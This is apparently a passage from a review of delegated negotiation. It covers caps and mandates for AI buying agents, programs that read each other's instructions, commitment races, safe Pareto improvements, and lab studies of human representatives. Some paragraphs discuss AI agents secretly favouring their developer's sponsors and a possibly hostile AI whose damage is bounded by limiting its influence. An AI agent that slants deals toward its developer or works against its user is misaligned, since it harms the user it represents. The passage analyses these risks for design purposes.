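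These results apply to questions on which the agent is the expert. The user knows better than the agent whether they would rather accept a 43-dollar concession than risk no deal. An ask-first band is therefore most useful for questions about what the user wants, and a cap for questions about what the bicycle is worth.

### One limit per issue or one for the whole deal

Most negotiations involve more than a price, so the user also has to decide what to limit. Suppose a hotel is buying fifty bicycles to rent to guests. It has agreed on the price with the seller, but not on how long the seller will repair the bicycles for free (issue A) or how soon the seller must deliver them (issue B). If the hotel gets everything it wants on an issue, it scores 70 points for A and 30 for B. The seller would score 30 for A and 70 for B. Either side can also win part of an issue and score in proportion.

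Splitting both issues evenly gives each side 35 + 15 = 50 points. If the hotel gets the long repair guarantee and the seller picks the delivery date, each side gets 70.

A cautious hotel manager might tell the agent to win at least half of each issue. That instruction rules out the trade, because the hotel would get nothing on delivery. A mandate to win at least 50 points overall allows the trade. The table shows the best deal that treats both sides equally when both agents have the same kind of mandate.

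| Both agents' mandate | Points for each side |
|---|---|
| At least half of each issue | 50 |
| At least 40 percent of each issue | 54 |
| At least 50 points overall | 70 |
| At least 65 points overall | 70 |

The form of a limit can matter more than how strict it is. Loosening the limit on each issue from 50 to 40 percent gains each side only 4 points. The 50-point and 65-point limits both allow the best trade, even though the 65-point limit is far stricter.

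The wrong form of restriction can prevent a deal. If the hotel's agent must win at least half of each issue and the seller has no such rule, the seller can get at most 50 points. A seller who could get 55 from another customer will walk away, even though a deal worth 70 to each side is possible.

Thereze and Vaidya (2025), in *Delegated Contracting*, reach a related conclusion about price and quantity. In their model, a company's purchasing division bargains with a supplier who alone knows its own costs. The division knows better than headquarters how useful the goods are, but is too willing to spend the company's money. Under a standard assumption about how that usefulness varies, headquarters should let the division offer any terms that keep expected spending under a cap. Headquarters and the division disagree about how much to buy, but both want to pay as little as possible for any given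 quantity, so headquarters has no reason to interfere in the bargaining. A simple limit on quantity could distort the division's offers. Under further assumptions, headquarters can get the same result by setting a maximum price for each quantity.

### The cost of stating preferences

A limit on the whole deal works only if the agent knows how the principal values each part of it. Suppose the hotel manager mistakenly tells the agent that repairs and delivery matter equally, 50 points each. A seller who cares mostly about repair costs then offers immediate delivery and no guarantee. The agent counts 50 points and accepts, but the deal is worth only 30 to the hotel. Winning half of each issue would be worth 50 points to the hotel whatever the true weights are. Limits on each issue are cruder, but they require less information and protect better against a badly written mandate.

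Preferences the principal never mentions are a greater danger. Suppose the manager forgets to say who should pay if the bicycles arrive damaged. An agent that maximizes its points will give up all protection against damage for a slightly earlier delivery. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites two studies of this problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare instructing an AI system to writing a contract that can't cover every situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) give conditions under which an agent that pursues an incomplete version of a person's goals leaves that person worse off. The hotel can guard against some of this by telling the agent to either keep the seller's standard terms or ask when the mandate doesn't cover something.

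Answering questions takes the user's time, so the agent needs a way to decide when to ask one. In 2017, Tim Baarslag and Michael Kaisers proposed that an automated negotiator decide by comparing how much the answer could improve the deal with how much the question would bother the user.

Suppose a seller offers a bicycle with a child seat for $90. The package is worth $110 to the user if they have a small child and $80 if they don't, and the agent thinks the two cases equally likely. Buying without asking gains the user $5 on average. If the agent asks first, it buys only when the package is worth $110, which gains $20 half the time, or $10 on average, so the question is worth $5. If the price were $70, the agent should buy either way, so the question would be worth nothing even though the agent is just as uncertain about the child.

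The same arithmetic gives the price range in which the agent should ask first. If each interruption costs the user $2, the agent should buy without asking below $84, ask between $84 and $106, and decline anything above $106. The range narrows as the user's time becomes more valuable, and narrows further if another buyer might take the bicycle while the agent waits for a reply.

### A cap that must also persuade the seller

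In a real negotiation, the user may need the same cap both to guard against the agent and to win a concession from the seller, as in the bicycle example. Hongbin Cai (2000) studied representatives who bargain for a constituency, and Cai and Walter Cont (2004) combined commitment and agency problems in one model of delegated bargaining.

In the earlier case of a seller who believes the agent's cap, the best cap was $80 and gained the user $20 on average. The bicycle was worth exactly $100 to the user. Now suppose it is equally likely to be worth $120 or $80, and the agent can tell which from the seller's photos. The best cap the user can set in advance is still $80, with an average gain of $20. An agent that may choose the cap after seeing the photos would set it at about $93 for the better bicycle and $67 for the worse one, raising the user's average gain to $22.22.

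If the agent overrates every bicycle by $10, the gain falls to $21.67, which still beats the fixed cap. If it overrates them by $30, the gain falls to $19.44, and the user would have done better to fix the cap in advance. As in Holmström's model, discretion is worth giving when the benefit of what the agent learns exceeds the loss from its bias.

But a seller who has just watched the agent choose a cap has good reason to think it could choose another. The $22.22 figure holds only if the seller believes the new cap as readily as the old one. The user might keep some of both advantages by fixing a formula in advance, such as a percentage of the shop's price for the same model in the same condition. The agent could then respond to the facts, and the seller could check that the agent hadn't chosen the cap itself.

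### Agents without a commission

An AI agent can be biased in Holmström's sense without wanting anything for itself. Its developer may have built it to favor certain sellers, or its training may have left it too eager to agree. The user rarely knows how large the bias is. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the uniform version of the model to AI, where the cap can represent a limit on spending or on the use of tools. If the bias is unknown, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. For an agent that is equally likely to be unbiased or to overspend by $40, the best cap is about $122. For an agent known to overspend by $20, it is $130, even though the average bias is the same. The cap is tighter under uncertainty because large biases do disproportionate harm.

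The formula also covers an agent that is loyal but makes mistakes. Suppose it misjudges the right amount by $20, too high half the time and too low the other half. The best cap is again $130. The right amount is never above $150, so whenever this agent would spend more than $130, it must have overestimated. The user should set a minimum of $70 for the same reason, since a bicycle that the agent values at $60 is probably worth more. This assumes that the errors are random, but a seller who can mislead the agent will push all of them upward.

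The case against having the user approve each deal is weaker if the AI agent's only fault is that it makes mistakes. A program has no obvious reason to search less carefully because the user often overrules it, so Aghion and Tirole's argument about effort may not apply. An honest program also would not exaggerate to get its way, and the user can learn from its advice as well as from its choices. These points do not extend to an agent that serves its developer. Such an agent can describe a sponsored bicycle in glowing terms, and the user will have trouble telling this bias from an honest mistake. Even without a deliberate slant, the choice of developer can affect who gains, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found in simulated supply contracts.

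An agent that shares the user's goals but starts from different beliefs can sometimes serve the user better. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds that a principal may do best with an agent who is less certain than they are about which option is right, because that agent considers more options. A user convinced that only a racing bicycle will do might be better served by an agent that also looks at touring bicycles. Kováč and Krähmer (2013) propose in *Optimal Sequential Delegation* that the principal let the agent choose between mandates at the start, which helps only if the agent knows how well it can judge what it will learn.

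Holmström's model assumes that the agent wants roughly what the user wants. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that may be entirely hostile. In its example, a designer uses an AI's predictions to decide which patients to treat, and controls what the AI can learn about them. If 25 percent of patients need treatment, and the AI receives only a trait that separates 1 percent of patients from the rest, a hostile AI can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 percent. Giving the AI influence over more patients improves the best possible outcome but worsens the worst. A company could similarly let a new agent negotiate only one purchase in a hundred, which would limit the damage even if the agent wasted all the money it was allowed to spend.

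The user also needs more loyalty from an agent that will face a wider range of decisions. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove that a principal willing to delegate every decision that might arise must regard the agent's values as almost identical to their own. Delegating one kind of decision can still benefit the principal despite a serious mismatch in values, if the agent is accurate enough or has options the principal lacks. An agent that writes to thirty sellers, when the user would have written to two, may find a bicycle so much better that the user gains even after overpaying by $20. But it will also meet sellers the user would never have encountered, including some who are good at deceiving AI agents.

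## Theory of machine agents whose instructions the other side can read

A seller who deals with a human agent has to guess the agent's private instructions. If the agent is a program, the user can let the seller read its instructions and perhaps prove that the agent runs on them. The user can then make a commitment with almost no effort, whereas Schelling's bargainers had to arrange bets or make themselves unreachable. The user can also make the commitment conditional, so that the agent demands one price from a flexible seller and another from a seller who has also committed.

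### A demand that depends on the other side's instructions

Suppose a sale would create a surplus of $100 for the user's agent and the seller's agent to divide. The user and the seller can each leave their agent flexible or commit it to demanding $70. Two flexible agents settle on $50 each. A flexible agent that meets a committed one accepts the remaining $30. Two committed agents make no deal.

Committing is better for the user only if the seller is less than 40 percent likely to commit. If each side commits with a probability of 40 percent, neither can gain by changing its plan. The negotiation then fails 16 percent of the time, and each side averages $42 instead of $50.

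The user can also give the agent a conditional instruction to demand $70, but only $50 if the other agent is committed too. The table shows what the user gains in each case.

| User's instruction | Seller's agent is flexible | Seller's agent always demands $70 | Seller's agent has the conditional instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | $50 | $30 | $30 |
| Always demand $70 | $70 | $0 | $0 |
| $70, but $50 if the other agent is committed | $70 | $0 | $50 |

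The conditional instruction is never worse for the user than the plain $70 demand, and two agents that both have it split the $100 evenly. But it still gets no deal against a plain $70 demand, because $50 and $70 add up to more than $100.

A seller who can commit to an instruction and show it before the user has chosen anything therefore still prefers the plain demand. The user's best reply is to stay flexible and take $30, which leaves the seller $70. If the seller showed the conditional instruction instead, the user would copy it and the seller would receive $50.

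### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave a general theory of instructions that the other side can read. Each player submits a program that can read the other programs as files before it acts. In one example, two programmers decide whether to share disk space. Both gain if both share, but each is better off not sharing, whatever the other does. Each can submit a program that shares if the other program is identical to it and otherwise refuses. When both submit this program, both share. A programmer who submitted anything else would lose the use of the other's disk, so neither has a reason to change, which makes the pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

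Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least what they could secure against opponents determined to hurt them. Each program follows the agreed behavior unless another player's program is different, in which case it punishes that player. In the $100 game, a flexible agent can always secure $30, so programs can sustain any average division from 30/70 to 70/30.

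Some good outcomes also require a shared lottery. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which two players each fight or give way. A player who fights gets 10 if the other gives way and 2 if the other also fights, while a player who gives way gets nothing. If they randomize separately, they can't both average more than about 3.1, but a shared coin toss to decide who gives way would bring each an average of 5. The paper shows that conditional commitments can produce this result too, with a lottery that neither player can rig, while leaving both players free to make no commitment.

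Conditional commitments can contradict each other, however. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. They solve this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other rather than on the resulting price, and by allowing only texts that lead to a definite price.

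Tennenholtz's programs are fragile because they cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an agent written in C++ would refuse to cooperate with an equivalent one written in Python. It proposes agents that look for a proof that the other side will cooperate, so they don't have to be identical. The agents in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) instead simulate the other program and respond to what it does. To keep two such agents from simulating each other forever, each one has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations averages 20 steps. Simulation works even on programs that are hard to interpret, but each side needs a runnable copy of the other's agent, and few companies would hand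 one over.

None of these results determines which deal the two sides will reach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that agreeing on a particular deal may require agreeing on what would have happened without one. For example, the user might submit a program that takes $60 if the seller submits the same text, and otherwise demands $70. If the seller submits a program that makes the same demands on the seller's behalf, the texts don't match and the agents reach an impasse. The two sides are then bargaining over which program to use.

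### The race to commit first

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger when everyone sees the advantage of committing early. It concerns *consequentialists*, here meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent accepts $30 from a seller who has committed to $70, even if the seller did this purely to exploit it. Anyone who expects to bargain with a consequentialist therefore wants to commit before it does. If both sides hurry, they can make incompatible commitments.

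Being able to read the other side's instructions doesn't prevent both sides from making incompatible commitments if reading takes time. Suppose each side commits at a random moment within the same hour, and the other needs six minutes to verify the commitment. In 19 percent of cases, both will commit before either can verify the other's commitment. If they race to commit first, both commit to $70 at the start, and an impasse is certain. Committing early also prevents the agent from using anything it could learn later, for example from the seller's photos.

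The user can remove the seller's advantage by adopting the conditional instruction before reading the seller's and keeping to it regardless. A seller who knows this gains nothing by simply demanding $70. But the user's policy is also an early commitment, so the two sides can't agree if the seller has committed to a different idea of a fair split, such as 60/40 because the seller is delivering the goods.

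### Making a clash harmless

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way to make clashes between agents less harmful without making the agents less stubborn. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves neither principal worse off than under the original instructions, however the agents would have played.

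In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can send an army to demand the desert, or give up the desert and only defend the country's existing territory. If one country demands and the other gives way, they score 2 and 0. If both give way, each scores 1. If both demand, a war costs each of them 3. The countries can't predict what their commissions will do, so they change the instructions as follows:

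1. Neither commission may raise an army. It may only send the country's leader to demand the desert, or give way.
2. If both leaders demand the desert, each commission must count this as a loss of 3, as if it were a war. In reality, each country scores 1.
3. The instruction applies only if the other country gives its commission the same one. Otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbor.

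Each commission now faces the same choice with the options renamed, so it should choose as it would have before. A commission that would have given way still does. If both would have sent armies, the two leaders now make demands instead, and nobody gets hurt.

In the $100 game, the principals could agree that if both agents insist on $70, the sale goes ahead with an even split, but each agent still counts the outcome as $0. If the agents clash 16 percent of the time, as before, each side's average rises from $42 to $50. The false score is essential because agents that cared about the real result would lose so little from a clash that they would always demand $70. A user would then get $50 instead of $70 whenever the seller would otherwise have given way.

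Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the instructions are binding and visible to both sides. They also assume that an agent never picks an option when another would be better for it whatever the other side does, that removing such options doesn't affect its other choices, and that it plays games with the same structure in the same way. A language model might not satisfy the last assumption, because its choices can depend on how the options are worded.

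Sometimes one principal can make the improvement alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource, and one wastes effort guarding it because the other has an incentive to steal it. If the second robot's owner commits it to not stealing, and adjusts its scores so that its other choices stay the same, the first robot can stop guarding and both owners gain.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid false scores by changing the real payoffs. One of their methods brings in an outside party, much like an insurer. In the $100 game, for example, if the agents clash, the sale could still go ahead, but the two sides would pay the outsider $65 and keep $17.50 each. After any other result, the outsider would add $10 to the $100.

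| User's original gain | User's gain with the outsider |
|---|---|
| $70 | $70 |
| $50 | $55 |
| $30 | $40 |
| $0 | $17.50 |

Each new amount is three-quarters of the old one plus $17.50, so an agent that maximizes the real payoff has the same reasons as before to commit or stay flexible. Each side now averages $49 and the outsider averages $2. But the outsider loses money if clashes happen less than about 13 percent of the time, and the two sides could cheat by secretly agreeing never to clash.

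### Would each side accept the compromise?

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that principals have no idea how their agents will play. But a user who expects the seller to give way may see no need for a compromise, and may fear that accepting one would weaken their own position. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) consider principals who do have such expectations.

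In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Both principals expect the other to yield, so both assistants insist on their favorite slot and no meeting takes place. A *renegotiation program* first works out what the two original programs would do. If they would fail to agree, and both renegotiation programs name the same better result, such as slot 3, the assistants choose that. Otherwise they follow the original programs. A principal loses nothing by adding this step, as long as the other side doesn't respond by bargaining harder.

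The programs still have to name the same compromise. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list a set of acceptable results, which can depend on the other program. Under their assumptions, each principal is willing to accept enough results to guarantee each side at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. This minimum is 1 each for the meeting and $30 each in the $100 game.

In an ordinary price negotiation, this guarantee can be worthless. Selling the bicycle at either $60 or $100 is efficient, but the seller gains nothing at $60 and the user gains nothing at $100. Each side is therefore guaranteed only what it would get without a deal.

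The guarantee may also change what the agents demand. If a clash in the $100 game pays each side $30, demanding $70 is never worse than being flexible. Both sides may then always demand $70 and get $30 each, down from an average of $42. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open which realistic conditions would violate their assumptions. They also assume that the programs can read each other's code exactly and that both sides know each other's payoffs.

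*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to private information. In its model, an agent can reveal what it knows on the condition that the other agent has made a suitable commitment. For example, the bicycle user's agent might disclose the $100 reservation value only to a seller's agent that is bound to reveal its own minimum and split the difference. Under certain conditions, agents that can do this can reach fully efficient deals.

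### Proving the point in dispute

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) examines what one side would have to prove to the other. In its model, the seller's agent and the user's agent have different information about what an item is worth to the user, and each follows a fixed rule for sharing that value.

Suppose both rules leave the user a quarter of the bicycle's value. The seller's agent has seen the service record, estimates the value at $110 and asks for $82.50. The user's agent estimates it at $100 and will pay at most $75. There is no sale, even though the two rules are identical. In general, if the seller promises the user a share *η* of the seller's estimate *m*ˢ, and the user requires a share *σ* of the user's estimate *m*ᴮ, they can trade only if

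(1 − *η*)*m*ˢ ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*ᴮ

Showing the user's agent the bicycle's service record might save this sale. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not, because the user's agent would still value the bicycle at $100. If the user's agent instead suspects that the seller's agent broke its rule and raised the price because the user seemed rich, that proof will settle the matter and the service record won't. And if the seller promises the user 10 percent while the user insists on 25, one of them has to change their agent's mandate, whatever the agents can prove.

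Proof that the agent followed a restrained rule protects the user from overcharging, but proof of a high estimate can simply justify a higher price. Sellers may therefore supply too little proof of restraint, because they ignore what buyers save on checking, and too much proof of high estimates.

Xie finds that proof of the seller's restraint can lead both principals to demand less. In an example with goods worth either $100 or $300, a seller who can't prove restraint lets the agent charge high prices, and the user demands at least 25 percent of the estimated value. With proof, the seller holds the agent to lower prices and the user asks for only 5 percent. The seller's average payoff, including the value of future business but not the cost of the proof, rises from $85 to $110. The user's rises from $24 to $56.

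Xie claims only that this case can occur. It does so only if the stricter mandate costs the user between $21.99 and $22.78 in setup and mistaken refusals. At a lower cost, the user would keep demanding 25 percent despite the proof, and at a higher cost, the user would have asked for 5 percent all along.

### What a proof would require and what it would miss

A full proof has to cover what the principal authorized, which data the agent used, and whether the approved program produced the offer. A signed payment mandate might cover the authorization. Cryptography or special hardware can show that a particular program ran on declared inputs, but not that the inputs were accurate. In Xie's simple benchmark, total coverage is the product of the coverage at each stage, so three proofs that each cover 80 percent of their stage together cover 51 percent.

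Language models add a difficulty because their written instructions don't fully determine what they do. A seller who reads "never pay more than $70" in a prompt can't be sure the model will obey. Ordinary code that blocks any payment above $70 is easier to verify. The user can also show the seller this code without revealing the rest of the mandate, where the user may have written that the bicycle is worth $100.

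The parties may not need to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) builds safe Pareto improvements from promises that the other side can check afterwards. Checking afterwards is easier to arrange than reading code, but it only deters a party that will suffer for breaking its word.

Even a perfect proof of the agent's instructions can't show that the bicycle is worth what the agent estimates, or that the mandate matches what the user wants. Proof of a $70 cap also doesn't stop the user from sending a second agent with a $90 cap, or from phoning an hour later to offer $80.

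## Laboratory experiments with human representatives

The models of commitment predict that a principal who restricts an agent will sometimes get a better price and sometimes lose the deal. Both predictions are hard to check in everyday bargaining, because nobody knows what both sides would have accepted. Experimenters solve this problem by assigning the reservation values. If they tell a student buying a bicycle that it is worth $100 to her, and the student selling it that it is worth $60 to him, the pair loses $40 by failing to agree. Experimenters can then compare the results of pairs who bargain in person with those of pairs who use agents.

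### Agents and contracts as commitments

Pairs who bargain face to face in the laboratory are very good at reaching efficient deals, yet negotiations elsewhere often break down. *Bargaining Through Agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000) argues that the results differ because real principals usually send agents, while laboratory subjects have mostly bargained for themselves. Clashes between committed agents are one possible explanation for the breakdowns.

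An agent can also help a principal without committing them to anything. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers some division of a sum of money and a responder either accepts it or leaves both players with nothing. If the players cared only about money, the responder would accept $1 out of $100. The proposer doesn't need an agent to make the offer binding, because the rules already make it final. Even so, proposers who made their offers through a delegate ended up with a larger share, both when the experimenters required a delegate and when proposers could choose whether to use one.

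The principal gained here for a reason that the commitment models leave out. Responders often reject a small share out of resentment, which a delegate may reduce. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people accept an unfair offer more readily if it comes from a party with no stake in the outcome or from a random device. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found in 2012 that people punish an unfair decision less when somebody else has made it on the principal's behalf, even though they understand that the principal delegated it to avoid punishment. A bicycle seller might likewise be less offended by a low offer from the user's agent than from the user.

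Responders who delegated got a smaller share when the proposer couldn't observe the terms of the delegation, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. This kind of delegation should have made no difference according to Katz's argument about secret contracts, and Fershtman and Kalai had found cases in which it should help. A user who sends an agent with a secret mandate to answer a seller's final price may therefore face a higher price than if they had answered in person.

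Principals may also decline a commitment that theory recommends. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), two firms compete in one market, and each firm's manager decides how much to produce. Each owner first chooses whether to pay the manager for profit alone or to add a bonus for sales. The bonus gives the manager a reason to produce more, and if the rival manager responds by producing less, the firm with the bonus earns more profit. Theory therefore predicts that both owners will offer the bonus, although both then earn less than if neither had.

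The owners in the experiment rarely offered the bonus. They were right to use the simple contract, because when only one manager had the bonus, the managers didn't play as the theory predicts. Likewise, a cap on what the bicycle agent can pay wouldn't help the user if the seller believed the cap was real but still refused to lower the price.

Bazerman, Neale and colleagues (1992), in *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes*, compared negotiations over the sale of a property with an agent, with a mediator and with no intermediary. The price was higher with an agent than without one, but more negotiations ended in impasse. Commitment theory predicts both effects. A mediator had no effect on the price.

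A commission could produce the same two effects without any commitment. If the bicycle seller must pay an agent $10 when the sale goes through, the seller needs at least $70 instead of $60. If the two sides settle halfway between their limits, the price rises from $80 to $85, but the seller keeps only $75. A buyer who would pay at most $65 can no longer get the bicycle. The higher price in the experiment is therefore weak evidence that the principal gained. Bazerman and colleagues also found that agents took a smaller percentage when the range of possible prices was narrower, so agents seem to absorb part of the loss when there is less to share. An AI agent that charges no commission would avoid this problem, and its effect on prices and impasses could be quite different.

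### Representatives who must answer for the deal

Psychologists have mostly varied *accountability*, the extent to which representatives must justify a deal to the people they represent, who may then evaluate or reward them. Accountability is different from authority, since a representative with full authority to sign a contract may still have to defend it later, and one with no authority to sign may never have to explain what they said.

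Accountability usually makes people bargain harder. *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations* (Gelfand and Realo, 1999) reviews two decades of experiments, most of them American. In a 1972 experiment by Alan Benton, in which one side's gain was the other's loss, accountable representatives rejected more offers, made fewer concessions, took longer to finish and reached more unequal deals. Richard Klimoski and Ronald Ash found similar resistance to concessions in 1974.

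The harm is greater when the two sides could have traded across issues. Peter Carnevale, Dean Pruitt and Scott Seilheimer tested such a negotiation in 1981. Representatives under high accountability made more threats, declared more of their positions final, tried harder to dominate each other and earned less than those under low accountability. If the hotel's agent and the bicycle supplier's agent both behave like this, they are unlikely to discover that one side cares about repairs and the other about delivery.

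Part of the reason is that representatives guess that their principals want toughness. Charles Gruder found in 1971 that representatives thought the people they represented cared more about winning than they themselves did. Two years later, Benton and Daniel Druckman gave some accountable representatives cooperative instructions, some competitive instructions and some none. Those with no instructions had similar goals to those told to compete, and rejected offers in much the same way.

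The average effect is modest, however. *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1993) combined the results of more than 70 published comparisons from 25 years of experiments. Druckman was testing Robert Blake and Jane Mouton's claim that belonging to a group is the main reason representatives refuse to compromise. Representing a group rather than oneself correlated 0.24 with reluctance to yield. If half of all negotiators make large concessions, this correlation means that roughly 38 percent of representatives do, compared with 62 percent of people who bargain for themselves. Representation ranked seventh of the eight factors studied. A competitive outlook and planning a strategy beforehand each had a correlation of 0.39.

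The results also varied widely between experiments. In most of them, representatives bargained harder than people negotiating for themselves, with correlations of up to 0.53. But in *Accountability to Constituents: A Two-Edged Sword* (1984), Orly Ben-Yoav and Pruitt found the reverse, with a correlation of −0.46. By the same rough conversion, 73 percent of representatives would make large concessions, compared with 27 percent of people negotiating for themselves. Without that experiment, the average correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.30.

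Druckman attributes the reversal to the cooperative outlook of the representatives in Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's experiment, who gave way because they wanted a settlement. This suggests that accountability strengthens whatever behavior the representative thinks is expected. Representatives will fight for a victory if they think the principal wants one, but will look for a deal that suits both sides if they think the principal wants to stay on good terms with the supplier.

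Gelfand and Realo tested this idea more directly. They recruited 102 American students, some white and some Asian American, and let them get acquainted in teams of two. They separated the teammates and told each one that the other was their "manager". Each student had 15 minutes to negotiate the terms of an advertisement with a student from another team. Both sides could gain by trading concessions on two of the four issues. A full trade would give each side 6,200 points, which counted toward a lottery for money.

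Students in the high-accountability group had to write a page justifying the deal to the manager, who would then evaluate it and decide how many of the lottery tickets the student received. In the low-accountability group, the deal was confidential and the two teammates split the tickets equally.

The effect depended on how *collectivist* the students were, meaning how much they valued ties and duties within a group. When accountability was high, pairs with higher collectivism scores were more willing to make concessions, reported more cooperative behavior and earned more points. When accountability was low, higher scores went with less of all three. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 51 pairs, and the researchers could not assign collectivism at random. But points are an objective measure, and they show that accountability can go with better deals as well as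 worse ones.

Gelfand and Realo found a similar pattern among 109 American and Estonian students who only read about a negotiation. Under high accountability, the more collectivist students expected the negotiation to be more cooperative. Gelfand and Realo chose Estonia because earlier work described Estonians as more collectivist, but the two national groups did not differ. The result therefore concerns individual attitudes, and a user can't infer from it how negotiators from a particular country will behave.

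In three experiments, Aaldering and Kopelman's *Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* found no consistent evidence that a potential future interaction with the other side leads representatives to concede. The mere possibility may be too weak a reason. A hotel that needs fifty bicycles this year may need spare parts from the same supplier next year, which gives its agent some reason to concede now to preserve the relationship. The agent has more reason to do so if the manager has said that the relationship matters, or if the two companies already have a repair contract.

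A representative's results also depend on what they have to justify. In one experiment, negotiators who had to explain how they reached a deal obtained higher gains than those who were accountable only for the result and those who were not accountable at all, although the latter two groups tended to divide the gains more equally. A hotel manager who asks an AI agent only "what discount did you get?" encourages it to fight over the discount, while asking which trades it explored gives it a reason to look for them.

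Accountability also weakens when several people share it. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, found the usual competitive response among people who negotiated alone, but team members shared the pressure and each felt little responsibility for the outcome. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* describes a game in which both sides do badly if neither gives way. Time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but its effect changed when they were accountable to others. A principal therefore can't assume that a deadline will make an agent more flexible.

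### Hawks, doves and permission to lie

Principals usually tell their agent something about how they want to bargain, and hostile messages seem to influence the agent more than conciliatory ones. Wolfgang Steinel and colleagues found in 2009 that a few constituents who favored competition were enough to make a representative less willing to concede, while only a clear majority favoring cooperation made a representative more conciliatory.

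A tough negotiator can gain more than a softer opponent. Aaldering and Kopelman found that when a representative of competitive constituents (hawks) negotiated with a representative of cooperative ones (doves), the hawks' representative gained more. This held both when the sides were dividing a fixed amount and when they could trade across issues. Hawks' representatives had the same advantage in two online studies, with 248 and 319 participants. In the second, representatives were less competitive when they didn't have to answer to their constituents, whether those were hawks or doves.

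Telling an agent to be tough can have side effects, as Hillie Aaldering, Alfred Zerres and Wolfgang Steinel found in a series of experiments published in 2020. They asked participants how willing they would be to use tactics such as making false promises, misrepresenting facts and attacking the opponent's network. They did not ask about ordinary hard bargaining, such as an extreme first offer.

In the first experiment, 173 people recruited online imagined negotiating with a rival team that had come up with the same idea for an advertising campaign. Those who represented a team were more willing to use the unethical tactics than those who negotiated for themselves, although nobody had told the representatives that lying was acceptable. The average ratings were 3.54 for representatives and 3.03 for the others on a seven-point scale.

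The second experiment varied what the constituents said. Each of 171 students received messages from four supposed team members, some tolerant of deception and some opposed to it. A control group learned nothing about the team's views.

| What the student learned about the four team members | Average willingness to use unethical tactics |
|---|---|
| None tolerates deception | 2.50 |
| One tolerates it | 2.86 |
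| Nothing | 3.67 |
| Three tolerate it | 4.38 |
| All four tolerate it | 4.50 |

Willingness rose steadily with the number of tolerant members, so here a small minority had no special influence. Clear disapproval had at least as much effect as clear permission. Compared with silence, unanimous opposition lowered the rating by 1.17 points, and unanimous tolerance raised it by 0.83.

The third experiment measured behavior rather than stated willingness. In it, 109 students negotiated with a programmed opponent for up to six rounds. They could attach ready-made messages to their offers, including false promises and misstatements of how many points an offer was worth to them. Students with tolerant constituents sent an average of 3.87 unethical messages, compared with 2.79 for those with neutral constituents and 1.76 for those with strict constituents. Only the difference between the tolerant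 and strict groups was statistically reliable.

The last two experiments, with 167 and 322 participants, tested messages that favored competition without mentioning deception. Representatives who received them were more willing to use unethical tactics than those with strict constituents, by 0.72 points in one experiment and 0.62 in the other. Their willingness did not differ reliably from that of representatives whose constituents tolerated deception. The researchers attribute this to *moral disengagement*, in which people come to feel that the usual rules don't apply to them or that somebody else is responsible.

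One conclusion drawn from the two experiments is that endorsing competition can by itself push a representative toward deception. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because neither experiment had a group that received no guidance. Part of the gap between the groups may come from the strict messages, which lowered people's willingness to deceive in the second experiment. A principal who wants a tough but honest agent still has good reason to state the ban on lying separately, because an instruction like "Get the best price you can" leaves the agent to guess whether lying is allowed.

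### Experiments on authority itself

Druckman's analysis covers eight factors, but not the size of a negotiator's authority. The closest factor is representation, and the strength of its effect seems to depend on the relationship between representatives and their superiors. Druckman notes that a representative in a hierarchy typically has less freedom to decide and more accountability. An experiment that compares such a representative with somebody who bargains alone therefore can't separate the effects of freedom and accountability.

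A 1968 experiment by Margaret Hermann and Nathan Kogan compared leaders, who negotiated for themselves, with delegates, who answered to leaders. The delegates yielded less, with a correlation of 0.39, but there were so few observations that chance could easily explain the difference. Leaders and delegates took about equally long on average, but the delegates' talks were either short or long, while the leaders' fell in between. The delegates who took longest were less satisfied with their leaders.

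Experimenters sometimes change authority along with accountability, without meaning to study authority. In their advertisement scenario, Gelfand and Realo told the low-accountability students that they had "complete authority" and would not have to justify their decisions. They told the high-accountability students that they would have to justify the deal, and that the manager's evaluation would help determine their salary. If the two groups had simply differed in how they saw the negotiation, either authority or accountability could have caused the difference.

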